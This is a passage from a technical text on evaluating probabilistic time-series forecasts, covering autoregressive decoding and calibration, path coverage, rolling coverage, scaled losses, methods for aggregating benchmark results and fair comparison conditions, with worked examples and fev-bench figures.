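
### Feeding forecasts back into the model

Many models can predict only a limited block of steps at once (64 for Chronos-Bolt). To forecast 256 steps, such a model predicts the first block, adds the prediction to the history as if it had already happened, and predicts the next block from there. The later intervals are then too narrow unless the method carries forward the uncertainty of the first block. Adler and colleagues describe three ways of feeding predictions back into the model.

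To forecast beyond one block, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM feed back a single path, the median or mean forecast. Suppose that a series changes every hour by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and that a model predicts the correct distribution within its first block of 64 steps. The standard deviation of the outcome grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is 8 at step 64 and 8.06 at step 65. But the median for step 64 is fed back as if it were an observed value, so the nominal 80% interval for step 65 is as narrow as the one for step 1 and covers only 13% of outcomes.

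Moirai 2.0 branches over quantiles instead. It makes nine copies of the history, extends each with the forecasts at a different decile, and predicts the next block from every copy. Each prediction has nine quantiles, so every step has 81 values, and the deciles of these values become the new forecast. In the example, the 80% interval covers 73% of outcomes at step 65. It is too narrow because no branch starts below the 0.1 quantile or above the 0.9 quantile, although a fifth of outcomes fall there.

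Toto samples whole paths. It draws a random value for each step from the predicted distribution, appends these values to the history, and continues. It repeats this many times and computes the quantiles at each step from the collected paths. The table compares the three methods in the example, assuming a large number of sampled paths.

| What the model feeds back | Times it runs per block | Coverage at step 65 | Coverage at step 128 |
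|---|---|---|---|
| The median path | 1 | 13% | 64% |
| Nine quantile paths | 9 | 73% | 67% |
| Sampled paths | typically 100 or more | 80% | 80% |

Sampling works perfectly here because only the last value matters for the future of this series. In most series, earlier values matter too, and models usually predict the steps within a block independently. A sampled path may therefore have very high demand at 6 p.m. and very low demand at 7 p.m., a drop that would not occur in real demand. The model then continues from this unrealistic history, which distorts its next block.

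Shorter blocks reduce this distortion, and a block of one step would remove it, because each new value would then depend on the values sampled before it. However, with shorter blocks the model feeds its predictions back more often, so errors build up faster. A 256-step forecast takes four rounds with blocks of 64 steps and sixteen with blocks of 16.

Adler and colleagues tested which effect is stronger. They made 256-step forecasts from histories of 512 observations on four of their six datasets: hourly product reviews, daily shop sales, glucose readings and crime reports. They varied the block length of Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 between 16 and 128 steps, and compared branching with 100 sampled paths. They also compared these models with TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast 256 steps without feeding predictions back.

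Every model that fed predictions back was overconfident, and shorter blocks made this worse. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the average coverage of central intervals was often more than 15 percentage points below the nominal level. Sampled paths generally had a lower calibration error than branching at the same block length. In these tests, the build-up of errors clearly mattered more than the distortion within blocks. Adler and colleagues rely on an earlier finding by TiRex's developers that feeding back a single path significantly harms probabilistic forecasts.

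TiRex and YingLong tended to be better calibrated, with no significant over- or underconfidence. They differ from the other models in many ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that avoiding feedback is the reason. The effect of block length is stronger evidence, because it appears when the same model forecasts the same data. Calibration problems were much smaller in forecasts of 64 steps. On the review, sales and crime data, the pretrained models' calibration error was still close to or below 0.05 at the 64th step.

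An evaluator should therefore find out how many steps a model predicts at once and report coverage separately before and after that point. In the example with the median path, coverage falls from 80% to 13% between steps 64 and 65, then recovers to 64% by step 128. An average over all 128 steps would show that coverage is too low, but not that the drop occurs at step 65.

### Coverage of a whole path

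Even if coverage is correct at every step, the outcomes may rarely stay inside the intervals for the whole forecast. Suppose the utility issues 90% intervals for each of the next 24 hours. If misses are independent, the chance that all 24 outcomes fall inside is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. For 96 steps, the chance is about 1 in 25,000.

Misses usually cluster, which raises the probability that the whole path stays inside its intervals. Suppose that each interval independently has a 2.5% chance of missing on four days out of five, and a 40% chance on the remaining days. Each interval still covers 90% of outcomes overall, but the whole path stays inside on 44% of days. If all 24 intervals missed together, it would stay inside on 90% of days. Coverage at each step is therefore a poor predictor of coverage of the path.

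The simplest way to cover a whole path is to divide the permitted misses equally among the steps. For 90% path coverage over 24 steps, each interval may miss with a probability of 10%/24, or 0.42%. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most 10% however the misses depend on each other. For normally distributed outcomes, the intervals must be 74% wider than ordinary 90% intervals. Path coverage is 90.5% if misses are independent, so little of this width is wasted, but it rises to 99.6% if they always coincide, and the intervals are then much wider than they need to be.

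*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) included a method of this kind in a comparison of eight ways to build 90% intervals, using 12-month forecasts of more than 3,000 monthly sales series. The path method reached 90% coverage at individual steps, as expected from intervals designed for the harder target of covering whole paths, but it did significantly worse on the interval score than the three best methods. This doesn't count against it as a way to cover paths, because the score rewards good 90% intervals for individual steps and so penalises the extra width that path coverage requires.

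Such intervals also require quantiles far in the tails. For 12 steps, the method uses the 99.2% quantile of past absolute errors, which requires at least 119 past errors for each step. For 720 steps, it would require at least 7,199 for each step. If a model outputs only deciles, its path coverage would therefore depend almost entirely on how the evaluator extrapolates the tails.

Whether path coverage matters depends on the decision:

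- If the utility buys electricity separately for each hour, it needs correct coverage at each step.
- If it wants to shut down a power station for a day, demand must stay below the remaining capacity in every hour. Suppose the 0.9 quantile equals that capacity in all 24 hours. The chance of a shortage at some point in the day is 10% if high demand always affects all hours together, but 92% if the hours are independent.
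- If it orders fuel for the whole day, only total demand matters. With a standard deviation of 50 megawatts in each hour, the standard deviation of the total is 245 megawatt-hours if the hours are independent and 1,200 if they move together perfectly.

For the power station and the fuel order, the evaluator can ask for a forecast of the day's highest or total demand. Each is a single number, so coverage and pinball loss apply as usual. A score for whole paths is more useful when the forecasts serve many different decisions.

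The pinball loss can't play this role, even when averaged over all steps, because it depends only on the quantiles at each step. The most common alternative is the energy score, which extends the CRPS to paths:

energy score = (mean distance from a sampled path to the outcome) − ½ × (mean distance between two sampled paths).

The distance between two paths is the square root of the sum of their squared differences at each step. Lower energy scores are better. With only one step, the energy score equals the CRPS.

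Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50 megawatts above normal at both 6 p.m. and 7 p.m. or 50 megawatts below normal at both times. A forecast that gives these two paths equal probability has an energy score of 70.7 − 35.4 = 35.4, after rounding. A forecast that treats the two hours as independent has four equally likely paths and a score of 85.4 − 42.7 = 42.7. Both forecasts have the same quantiles at each hour, so their pinball losses are identical.

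When paths are long, the energy score is only weakly sensitive to errors in the dependence between steps, and differences in accuracy at individual steps can easily outweigh the effect of those errors. The variogram score is more sensitive because it compares the observed differences between steps with those expected under the forecast. It doesn't detect errors that shift the whole path by the same amount, so it is best used with another score. Both scores require paths or a full joint distribution, which direct quantile models don't supply.

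Path coverage is easy to compute, but the estimate is imprecise because each window gives only one hit or miss, however many steps it has. With 20 independent windows and a true path coverage of 90%, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points.

### Coverage that drifts over time

Coverage can also change from one part of the test period to another. An evaluator can track this with rolling coverage, which is the coverage of the most recent forecasts, such as the last 100, at a fixed number of steps ahead. To summarise it in one number, Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, use the root mean squared coverage error:

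RMSCE = √(average of (Cₜ − (1 − α))²),

where Cₜ is the rolling coverage at time t. If rolling coverage is 100% for half of the test and 60% for the other half, overall coverage is 80%, but the RMSCE is 0.20.

Even a perfect forecaster has a nonzero RMSCE. If misses are independent, the rolling coverage of 80% intervals over 100 forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.04, so the RMSCE would be about 0.04. It would be about 0.09 over 20 forecasts and 0.02 over 400, but on daily data a rolling average over 400 forecasts covers more than a year and hides any difference between summer and winter. For forecasts many steps ahead, successive misses are correlated, which raises the expected RMSCE above these values.

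Cho and Matteson tested Chronos, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5 on four daily series, with forecasts up to 16 days ahead. On bike rentals in the Washington area, forecast errors were larger in summer, when demand peaks. The models' 80% intervals had overall coverage between 78% and 82%, but their rolling coverage fell below 60% at times.

They also tested methods that adapt intervals as outcomes arrive. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts its target miss rate, the share of outcomes that should fall outside their intervals, after every forecast. For 80% intervals, a miss lowers this rate by 0.8 of a fixed amount, which widens later intervals, and a hit raises it by 0.2 of that amount. One miss cancels four hits, so the rate can stay within a limited range only if about one in five outcomes falls outside its interval. In a long test, overall coverage will therefore be close to 80% almost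 regardless of how good the forecasts are.

Cho and Matteson's own method fits a GARCH model, a standard tool in finance for predicting volatility, to past forecast errors. It rescales the next interval according to the size of recent errors, while ACI uses only whether outcomes fell inside their intervals. The table shows results for Chronos, averaged over forecasts one to four days ahead.

| Series | Coverage, original intervals | Coverage, ACI | RMSCE, original intervals | RMSCE, ACI | RMSCE, GARCH method |
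|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 79.6% | 80.3% | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.051 |
| Colorado River flow | 82.2% | 80.4% | 0.089 | 0.192 | 0.062 |
| New York electricity demand | 76.2% | 79.5% | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.057 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena | 79.8% | 79.5% | 0.080 | 0.157 | 0.064 |

ACI's overall coverage is within half a percentage point of 80% on every series, but its rolling coverage is further from 80% than that of the original intervals. Its RMSCE is also worse than theirs for all three models at every horizon tested, a total of 36 comparisons. On electricity demand, someone who looked only at overall coverage would conclude that ACI had improved the intervals by more than 3 points. ACI probably does worse on rolling coverage and RMSCE because the pretrained models already widen their intervals when they forecast a volatile period, while ACI adjusts them only after the misses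 have begun.

The GARCH method had the lowest RMSCE in 34 of the 36 comparisons. At short horizons, its values were not far above the 0.04 that chance alone would produce. Its lead shrank at longer horizons, and on the nitrogen dioxide data the method was slightly worse than the original intervals for two of the models at 9 to 16 days. Cho and Matteson explain that multi-step GARCH forecasts soon return to the long-run average volatility, so they carry little information about distant days.

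Overall coverage is just as uninformative when comparing different settings of one adaptive method. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, ran 343 versions of conformal PID on the same simulated forecasts, with a target of 90%. All of them covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes, but the standard version had a mean width of 0.360 and the narrowest had 0.348. Nobody could have known in advance which version would be narrowest, so Liu and colleagues combined all of them, giving more weight to those that had done well so far, and got a mean width of 0.352. In rolling analyses, they also found a trade-off between width and local coverage, particularly after abrupt changes in the data.

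Most benchmark tasks have too few windows to compute rolling coverage in this way. With 20 windows, an evaluator can still compare the coverage of the first ten with that of the last ten. In the earlier example, the coverage of single windows had a standard deviation of 22 points. If misses within a window are as strongly correlated as they were there, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 10 points. An evaluator could detect only a large drift on one task, but a drift in the same direction on many tasks would be easier to detect.

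## Combining results from datasets with different units

Coverage is a percentage, so it means the same thing for megawatts as for grocery sales, but widths and pinball losses are in the units of the data. Suppose a model has an average pinball loss of 30 megawatts on the utility's demand and 0.3 units on the shop's sales. In a plain mean of the two, a 0.5% rise in the loss on demand would cancel the benefit of halving the loss on sales. If the utility reported demand in kilowatts, a rise of 0.0005% would be enough.

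An evaluator therefore has to choose what to divide each series' widths and losses by, and then how to combine the results across tasks.

### Dividing by a measure of scale

Papers on long-horizon forecasting usually standardise each series before forecasting it:

z = (y − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training data. Computing scores on z is the same as dividing every width and pinball loss by σ. The trouble is that σ measures how much a series moved during training, which may have little to do with how hard it is to predict. Take two series with the same random noise, with a standard deviation of 5. One fluctuates around a constant level, and the other also rises by 1 a day over 1,000 days of training data. If the trend is known, the correct 80% interval is 12.8 units wide for both. But σ is 5 for the first series and 289 for the second, so the standardised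 widths are 2.56 and 0.044.

Another remedy for widths is to divide by the range of the outcomes:

R = W/(largest outcome − smallest outcome).

The R in the coverage width-based criterion is the average interval width divided by the range of the outcomes. If demand ranges from 600 to 1,200 megawatts and the intervals average 190 megawatts, R is 0.32. One faulty meter reading of 0 doubles the range and halves R. The range also grows with the length of the test. For normally distributed outcomes, the correct 80% interval has an R of about 0.69 over 20 outcomes and 0.40 over 1,000. The same forecaster therefore looks much sharper in the longer test.

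GIFT-Eval uses the weighted quantile loss. As Meyer and colleagues describe it, the evaluator adds up the pinball losses over all series and steps in a dataset and divides by the sum of the absolute outcomes:

WQL = (1/9) Σ [2 Σ L(q)/Σ |y|], where the outer sum runs over the nine deciles.

Large series dominate the WQL. Suppose a dataset contains a city that uses 1,000 megawatts and nine villages that use 10 megawatts each, and a model's average loss is 5% of demand in each place. The city contributes 50 of the total loss of 54.5. Doubling the loss in all nine villages raises the WQL by 8%, the same as a 9% increase in the city's loss. This weighting may suit a utility that pays for every megawatt of error, but it doesn't suit someone who wants to know how well a model forecasts a typical series.

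The WQL also depends on where the scale's zero is. For temperatures around 10 °C, converting the data to kelvins makes the WQL about 28 times smaller, although the forecasts are the same. For net electricity imports, which can be positive or negative, the WQL's denominator may be close to zero.

GIFT-Eval's final results avoid part of this problem by dividing each model's WQL by that of the seasonal naive forecast on the same task. Both WQLs have the same denominator, so it cancels, leaving a ratio of two total pinball losses. The city still outweighs the villages in these totals.

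Both R and the WQL divide by a quantity computed from the test outcomes, so a forecaster can sometimes get a better expected score by reporting something other than the quantiles they believe. Suppose a test has a single outcome, equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The median is 2, but dividing the loss by the outcome gives more weight to errors on low outcomes, so the best forecast is 1. The effect is negligible when the divisor sums thousands of outcomes. Computing the divisor from the training data avoids the problem.

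The scaled quantile loss (SQL) in fev-bench uses such a divisor, the average error of the seasonal naive forecast in the training data:

a = (1/(T − m)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ|,

where T is the number of training observations and m is the number of steps in a season. For each series,

- scaled width = average width/a,
- scaled interval score = average interval score/a,
- scaled quantile loss = 2 × (average pinball loss over all steps and deciles)/a.

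The evaluator then averages the scaled scores over all the series. For the interval score, this average is the mean scaled interval score, which was used in the M4 forecasting competition. Because of the scaling, the city counts as much as each village. Shchur and colleagues chose the scaled quantile loss (SQL) for this reason.

SQL can become very large when a series hardly changed during training, because the loss is divided by a. Suppose an item sold one unit on each of two separate days in two years. With a weekly season, only four of the 723 differences are not zero, so a is 0.0055. In the 28-day test period, the only sale is three units on one day. If all nine quantile forecasts are 0, the average loss, with the factor of 2, is 3/28 = 0.107, and the SQL is 19.4. If 19 other items each have an SQL of 0.8, this one sale accounts for 56% of the dataset's total.

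Corani and colleagues warn that this divisor may inflate the influence of series with many zeros. They also test dividing by the mean of the training data and by the score, on the training data, of a forecast based on the distribution of all training values. For the item with two sales, both divisors are 0.0027, about half of a, so they would inflate its influence further. A series that was constant throughout training has a divisor of zero, so its scaled loss is undefined.

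It is safer to find such series before scoring and report them separately. Shchur and colleagues checked that the problem does not occur in fev-bench, but it does occur in BOOM, a large benchmark of software monitoring data. In *A Verifier from the Past*, Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had to treat 663 BOOM tasks separately because the seasonal naive forecast scored exactly zero on them.

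The choice of divisor often matters less than these examples suggest. *TimeRSI* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to deploy pretrained forecasters, reports fev-bench results under both the SQL and the WQL. Among its top sixteen systems, only two neighbouring pairs change places between the two scores. In one pair, TiRex is ahead of TimesFM-2.5 by 0.4 points on the SQL and behind it by 0.1 on the WQL. Corani and colleagues compared two models on three collections of sales and spare-parts data and reached the same decision with all three of their divisors. They still recommend checking results with at least two divisors.

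### Four ways to combine tasks

The table shows made-up scaled quantile losses for two models and the seasonal naive baseline on three tasks, followed by four ways to combine them.

| | Seasonal naive | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Electricity demand | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Website visits | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mean scaled score | 1.80 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
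| Geometric mean of relative scores | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Average rank | 3.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Average win rate | 0% | 83% | 67% |

Model A ranks first on the mean scaled score, mainly because of its lead of 0.20 on road traffic, where all the losses are large. Model B's lead of 0.10 on website visits counts for half as much, although B's loss there is a third lower than A's.

The relative score is a model's score on a task divided by the baseline's. On website visits it is 0.75 for A and 0.50 for B. The geometric mean combines the relative scores by taking the R-th root of their product, where R is the number of tasks. It puts B first because it depends on percentage differences. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean, so it is 30% for A and 37% for B.

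An ordinary average of relative scores would depend on which model is the baseline. Suppose model A has half of model B's loss on one task and twice its loss on another. Whichever model is the baseline, the other has relative scores of 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so it looks worse than the baseline. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

More generally, let Aᵣ, Bᵣ and Nᵣ be the scores of two models and the baseline on task r. The ratio of the two geometric means is

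[Π (Aᵣ/Nᵣ)/(Bᵣ/Nᵣ)]^(1/R) = [Π Aᵣ/Bᵣ]^(1/R).

The baseline's scores cancel, so changing the baseline changes every skill score but not the order of the models. However, Shchur and colleagues limit relative scores to the range from 0.01 to 100, and they point out that the cancellation fails if a score hits either limit.

Without the limits, a single task could decide the ranking, and even with them, one task can have a large effect on the score. If a model has a skill score of 47.3% over 100 tasks and its relative score on one task falls from 0.5 to 0.01, its skill score rises to 49.3%. Very easy tasks, where losses are close to zero, are therefore worth examining separately.

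Average rank and average win rate use only the order of the models on each task. Aksu and colleagues reported average ranks for GIFT-Eval so that no single dataset would skew the result. A model's average win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models, across all tasks, in which it has the lower score. A tie counts as half a win.

The two measures always order the models identically. In a field of M models, the model in third place on a task loses to two models and beats the other M − 3. In general,

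win rate on a task = 1 − (rank − 1)/(M − 1).

Win rate and rank are linearly related, so the relation also holds for their averages over tasks. Among fev-bench's 21 models, a win rate of 91.4% corresponds to an average rank of 2.7. Shchur and colleagues prove that Elo-type ratings also put the models in the same order when every model runs on every task.

Adding a model to a comparison can reverse the order of two others when they are ranked by win rate. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, so their win rates are 60% and 40%. Then model C is added, and it comes last on the three tasks that A won and between B and A on the other two. A's win rate stays at 60%, but B's rises to 70%, even though neither model's forecasts have changed. The skill score does not have this problem, because it depends only on a model's own scores and the baseline's.

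Ranks also ignore the size of a difference. *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a modified way of running Chronos-2 that has lower point error than the ordinary way on 55% of fev-bench tasks, but the average reduction in error is only 0.2%.

Choudhry and colleagues found a similar mismatch on GIFT-Eval. Their method averages a model's forecasts from several altered versions of the same history. It improved PatchTST-FM-R1 on 64 tasks and worsened it on 28, while it improved Chronos-2 on 55 and worsened it on 38. But Chronos-2 had the larger average gain, both in point error (0.97% against 0.49%) and in quantile loss (1.07% against 0.19%).

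### Results on fev-bench

Shchur and colleagues report the average win rate and the skill score. The table shows 12 of their 21 models, scored by SQL over all 100 tasks. The figures include substitute scores for failed runs and for tasks whose data was in a model's training set.

| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% |
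| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 67.4% | 39.3% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 67.0% | 38.9% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 20.7% |
| CatBoost | 34.4% | 23.0% |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0.0% |

The two measures agree on the top three. FlowState has a higher win rate than Toto-1.0, but Toto-1.0 has a higher skill score, so its gains on the tasks where it does better must outweigh its losses elsewhere. Neither difference is large. FlowState's average rank is better by less than a fifth of a place, and its typical loss is about 1.5% higher.

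TabPFN-TS ranks sixth on win rate and fourth on skill score. It can use facts about the future, such as holidays and planned promotions, which most of the other models don't use. On the 42 tasks with inputs that change over time, using this information raises its skill score from 34.1% to 42.5%. TabPFN-TS probably has some very large leads on such tasks, and a win rate counts a large lead the same as a small one.

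By contrast, AutoETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing, has a clearly higher win rate than the seasonal naive forecast, but its skill score is far below zero. A model would get the same score if its loss were 10% below the baseline's on 90 of 100 tasks and 28 times the baseline's on the other ten. AutoETS's skill score for point forecasts is 2.3%, so the problem must lie mainly in its outer quantiles. The win rate alone does not show that its intervals are sometimes badly wrong.

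Both measures give every task the same weight, so the result depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. Shchur and colleagues recalculated the scores twice, first weighting seven domains equally and then weighting six groups of sampling frequencies equally. The order of the models barely changed, though with equal weight for the frequency groups, TabPFN-TS overtook Toto-1.0 on win rate, and the statistical ensemble overtook TFT, a neural network trained separately for each task.

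The mix of tasks matters more for a model whose relative performance depends on the forecast horizon. Among 17 models on GIFT-Eval, Meyer and colleagues' t0-alpha ranks 12th on short tasks, 9th on medium and 6th on long. Its overall rank of 11th therefore partly reflects the large number of short tasks.

Newer models have since overtaken Chronos-2. In *TimeRSI*'s results from October 2026, TimesFM-3 has an SQL skill score of 49.0%, compared with 47.3% for Chronos-2, 46.7% for t0-beta and 45.5% for TiRex-2. The paper's proposed agent-based system scores 51.2%. Google Research's *TimesFM-3* announcement uses average ranks instead, and places the model first among pretrained forecasters on fev-bench, GIFT-Eval and TIME. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a general model for tabular data, with no special training on time series, ranked sixth among 29 methods.

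The choice of measure also affects how the top models rank. *TiRex-2* (2026) reports that its model has a lower SQL than Chronos-2 on 51% of tasks, but a skill score 1.8 points lower. The 51% is one task away from an even split, which is well within chance. TiRex-2 does better on tasks with extra inputs known only for the past, and Chronos-2 does better when the inputs' future values are also known.

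Win rates from different papers are not directly comparable, because the papers compare different sets of models. Chronos-2 has a win rate of 91.4% in Shchur and colleagues' results and 92.4% in *Chronos-2* (2026), with a skill score of 47.3% in both. *WhatIf-Bench* takes its two measures from fev-bench but makes the skill score the main one.

### Short tests and skewed scores

In June 2026, Corani and colleagues objected to ranks and win rates for a different reason. When tests are short, these measures can rank a wrong model above the correct one, however many series the evaluator has. Their simulation, mentioned earlier for the 0.9 quantile, compares the correct normal forecast, whose standard deviation is 1, with a narrower one whose standard deviation is 0.85. The table shows results from 100,000 tests of each length.

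| Score | Outcomes per test | Tests won by the narrow forecast | Geometric mean of its relative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 4 | 45% | 0.995 |
| CRPS | 28 | 31% | 1.005 |
| CRPS | 100 | 16% | 1.006 |
| 0.9 quantile | 4 | 59% | 0.988 |
| 0.9 quantile | 28 | 38% | 1.014 |
| 0.9 quantile | 100 | 29% | 1.018 |
| 0.99 quantile | 4 | 91% | 0.934 |
| 0.99 quantile | 28 | 58% | 1.024 |
| 0.99 quantile | 100 | 37% | 1.061 |

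The relative scores use the correct forecast as the baseline, so a value below 1 favours the narrow forecast. The narrow forecast has the better average rank for the 0.9 quantile with 4 outcomes, and for the 0.99 quantile with 4 and 28 outcomes. The mean score favours the correct forecast in every row. With 4 outcomes, the geometric mean favours the narrow forecast for all three scores, even the CRPS, but it favours the correct forecast in the longer tests.

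The 0.99 quantile shows why this happens. The correct forecast is 2.33 and the narrow one is 1.98. When an outcome is below both, the narrow forecast is closer to it and has the lower pinball loss, by 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035. When an outcome is above both, the narrow forecast has the higher loss, by 0.99 × 0.35, which is 99 times as much. An outcome exceeds 1.98 only 2.4% of the time, so 91% of tests with four outcomes contain no outcome that high, and the narrow forecast has a slightly lower loss in all of them. In most of the remaining tests, its loss is much higher than the correct forecast's.

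Average rank depends only on which forecast does better in each test, so it favors the one that wins 91% of them. The mean also depends on the size of the differences, and that forecast's rare losses outweigh its many small gains. As tests get longer, more of them contain at least one outcome above the forecasts, and the two measures come to favor the same forecast.

Corani and colleagues measure this lopsidedness by the skewness of the losses, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. They consider values above 1 strong and above 5 extreme. For correct normal forecasts, the skewness is 1.9 for the CRPS, 3.7 for the interval score of an 80% interval, 8.2 for that of a 95% interval and 18.3 for the loss at the 0.99 quantile. An evaluator therefore needs more outcomes to get trustworthy ranks when the quantiles are further out.

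The same thing seems to happen with real data. Corani and colleagues compared two distributions for the sales of 30,490 items in the M5 competition. The Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so it tends to underestimate spikes in demand. The negative binomial distribution allows a larger variance. For the 0.975 quantile, the Poisson had the better average rank in short tests and the negative binomial in longer ones. For the 0.995 quantile, the Poisson had the better average rank at every length up to the full 28 days. The negative binomial had the better mean scaled score every time. The true distribution is unknown, but earlier research on irregular demand also supports the negative binomial, and its average rank was improving as the tests got longer.

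Corani and colleagues name fev-bench's win rate as an example of the problem and describe it as the fraction of series on which a model ranks first. That description isn't quite right, because Shchur and colleagues average each model's scaled loss over all series, windows and steps of a task before comparing models. Within a task, they already use the mean scaled score that Corani and colleagues recommend. The smallest task, weekly orders at a grocery delivery company, has 280 outcomes, and 88 of the 100 tasks have more than 1,000. The score also averages over the nine deciles, so it behaves more like the CRPS, under which the narrow forecast never won more than half of the tests.

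This is a good defence of fev-bench's published rankings, but correlation between outcomes weakens it for the smallest tasks. The 280 grocery outcomes come from seven series in five windows. If the losses within a window had a correlation of 0.3, like the misses in the earlier coverage example, the 280 outcomes would carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. In the simulation, that is still enough for the CRPS to favour the correct forecast more often than not, but it would not be enough for the pinball loss at the 0.99 quantile. The objection is therefore serious for anyone who uses fev-bench to rank 98% intervals by win rate.

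When tasks differ widely, those with large scaled losses, such as road traffic in the made-up example, have the most influence on the mean scaled score, and the choice of divisor partly determines which tasks these are. The mean is still the right tool for Corani and colleagues, who want to estimate an expected score over similar series. Choudhry and colleagues found that some variants of their method raised the skill score on fev-bench but worsened the plain mean of the scaled losses. A sensible compromise is to average within tasks, use the geometric mean across tasks, and check whether the mean scaled score gives the same ranking of methods. If it doesn't, a few tasks with large losses are usually responsible, and the evaluator should name them.

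### Averaging coverage and width

Coverage needs no scaling before it is averaged across datasets, but gaps above and below the target can cancel, just as they can between forecast steps. If a model's 80% intervals cover 95% of outcomes on one dataset and 65% on another, its average coverage is exactly 80%. A second model that covers 78% on both datasets has an average gap of −2 points. Average coverage therefore favors the first model, even though the second model's coverage is much closer to 80% on each dataset.

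Pooling all outcomes before computing coverage allows the same cancellation and makes the result depend mostly on the largest datasets. The largest task in fev-bench, traffic readings taken every five minutes in Seattle, has 930,240 outcomes. If a model's coverage of the 280 grocery outcomes fell from 80% to zero, its pooled coverage over these two tasks would fall by 0.02 percentage points.

The evaluator should instead average the absolute gaps, which gives 15 points for the first model and 2 for the second. Sampling error inflates this average, as it does PCE. To correct for this, the evaluator can average the squared gaps and subtract the average squared standard error. With a mean squared gap of 49 and standard errors of 5, this leaves 49 − 25 = 24, and the square root gives a typical true gap of about 4.9 points. Counting the tasks with coverage above and below the nominal level shows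 the direction of the errors.

To compare the widths of two models' intervals, one can take the ratio of their scaled widths on each task and then the geometric mean of these ratios. This mean can also hide opposite errors. For example, a model's 80% intervals might cover 95% of outcomes on one dataset and 65% on another. If the outcomes are normally distributed and the intervals are correctly centred, the intervals are 53% wider than they should be on the first dataset and 27% narrower on the second. The geometric mean of the ratios of actual to correct width is 1.06, so a summary would show perfect average coverage and intervals only 6% too wide, although neither dataset has usable 80% intervals. Errors in either direction worsen the interval score, so they don't cancel. The score is 17% above the best possible value on the first dataset and 7% above it on the second, and the geometric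 mean is 12% above.

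## Conditions for a fair comparison

A table of average scores rarely shows whether one model scored better than another because it forecasts better or because the two were tested differently.

### The same windows, inputs and versions

Every model should forecast the same steps of the same windows, at the same quantile levels, with access to the same history. Suppose one model forecasts all ten weeks of the utility's test, and another runs out of memory in the week of a cold snap. If the evaluator averages the available scores, the second model looks better because its average leaves out a difficult week, even if the two models' forecasts for the other nine weeks are identical. Scoring both on the nine weeks they share removes this advantage, but the evaluator should also report the failure.

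Missing readings can cause a similar problem. In most programming languages, comparing a number with a missing value gives "false", so simple code counts the reading as outside the interval. If 5% of readings are missing, correct 80% intervals have a measured coverage of 76%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* leaves such readings out of every calculation. They occur in ten of its 55 GIFT-Eval configurations.

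Software versions can also affect scores. Shchur and colleagues warn that an update to the data library pandas can change the sampling frequency the code detects. This can change the assumed season length, and therefore the divisor in every scaled score.

A fair comparison gives all models access to the same history, but they may use different amounts of it. The t0-alpha model reads up to 8,192 past steps, and cutting every model to the shortest limit would hide the benefit of a longer one. But giving a rival only 512 steps when it could read 8,192 puts it at a disadvantage.

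The evaluator must also decide whether to let models use extra inputs. On the 42 fev-bench tasks with inputs that change over time, Chronos-2 has a skill score of 47.0% with those inputs and 40.9% without them. Someone choosing a model to deploy should let each candidate use every input it supports. An evaluator who wants to know which model learns more from past values alone should withhold the extra inputs from all of them.

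One name can also cover more than one model. Meyer and colleagues point out that TiRex-2's results on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench come from two versions with the same architecture but different training data. The results therefore don't show how well either version would do on both benchmarks.

### Missing quantile levels

When a model outputs only deciles, the software or the evaluator has to fill in the ends of a 95% interval. The table shows how much the method used to fill them in matters for a model whose deciles are exactly right. The Student-t distribution in the table has three degrees of freedom, so extreme outcomes are much more common than under the normal distribution.

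| How the missing quantiles are filled in | Coverage of "95%" interval, normal outcomes | Coverage, Student-t outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Continue a straight line through the last two deciles | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| Fit a normal distribution to all the deciles | 95.0% | 90.4% |
| Add exponential tails through the last two deciles | 96.9% | 94.0% |

Cho and Matteson fit a normal distribution in this way, but only to get a starting scale, which they then correct using past errors. Without that correction, coverage matches the target for normal outcomes but falls almost 5 percentage points short for heavy-tailed ones.

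A model with worse deciles could easily have the better 95% interval. The safest comparison uses only the quantile levels that every model predicts. If users need 95% intervals, the evaluator should use the same method to extrapolate the outer quantiles for all decile-only models, name that method, and mark the models that predict those quantiles themselves.

Interpolating between two predicted quantiles does much less harm. For t0-alpha, six of the nine deciles that benchmarks score are interpolated. For a normal distribution, linear interpolation between the correct 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles puts the 0.8 quantile slightly too high, at a true level of 0.81. A 60% interval made this way covers 62% of outcomes.

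### An interval that needs no training

New models also look better when the baselines are weak. Manokhin (2026), in *Report the Floor*, a study published in June, tested an interval that needs no training and takes only a few lines of code. It uses split conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from past errors:

1. Forecast each past value with the value just before it, and record the size of the error.
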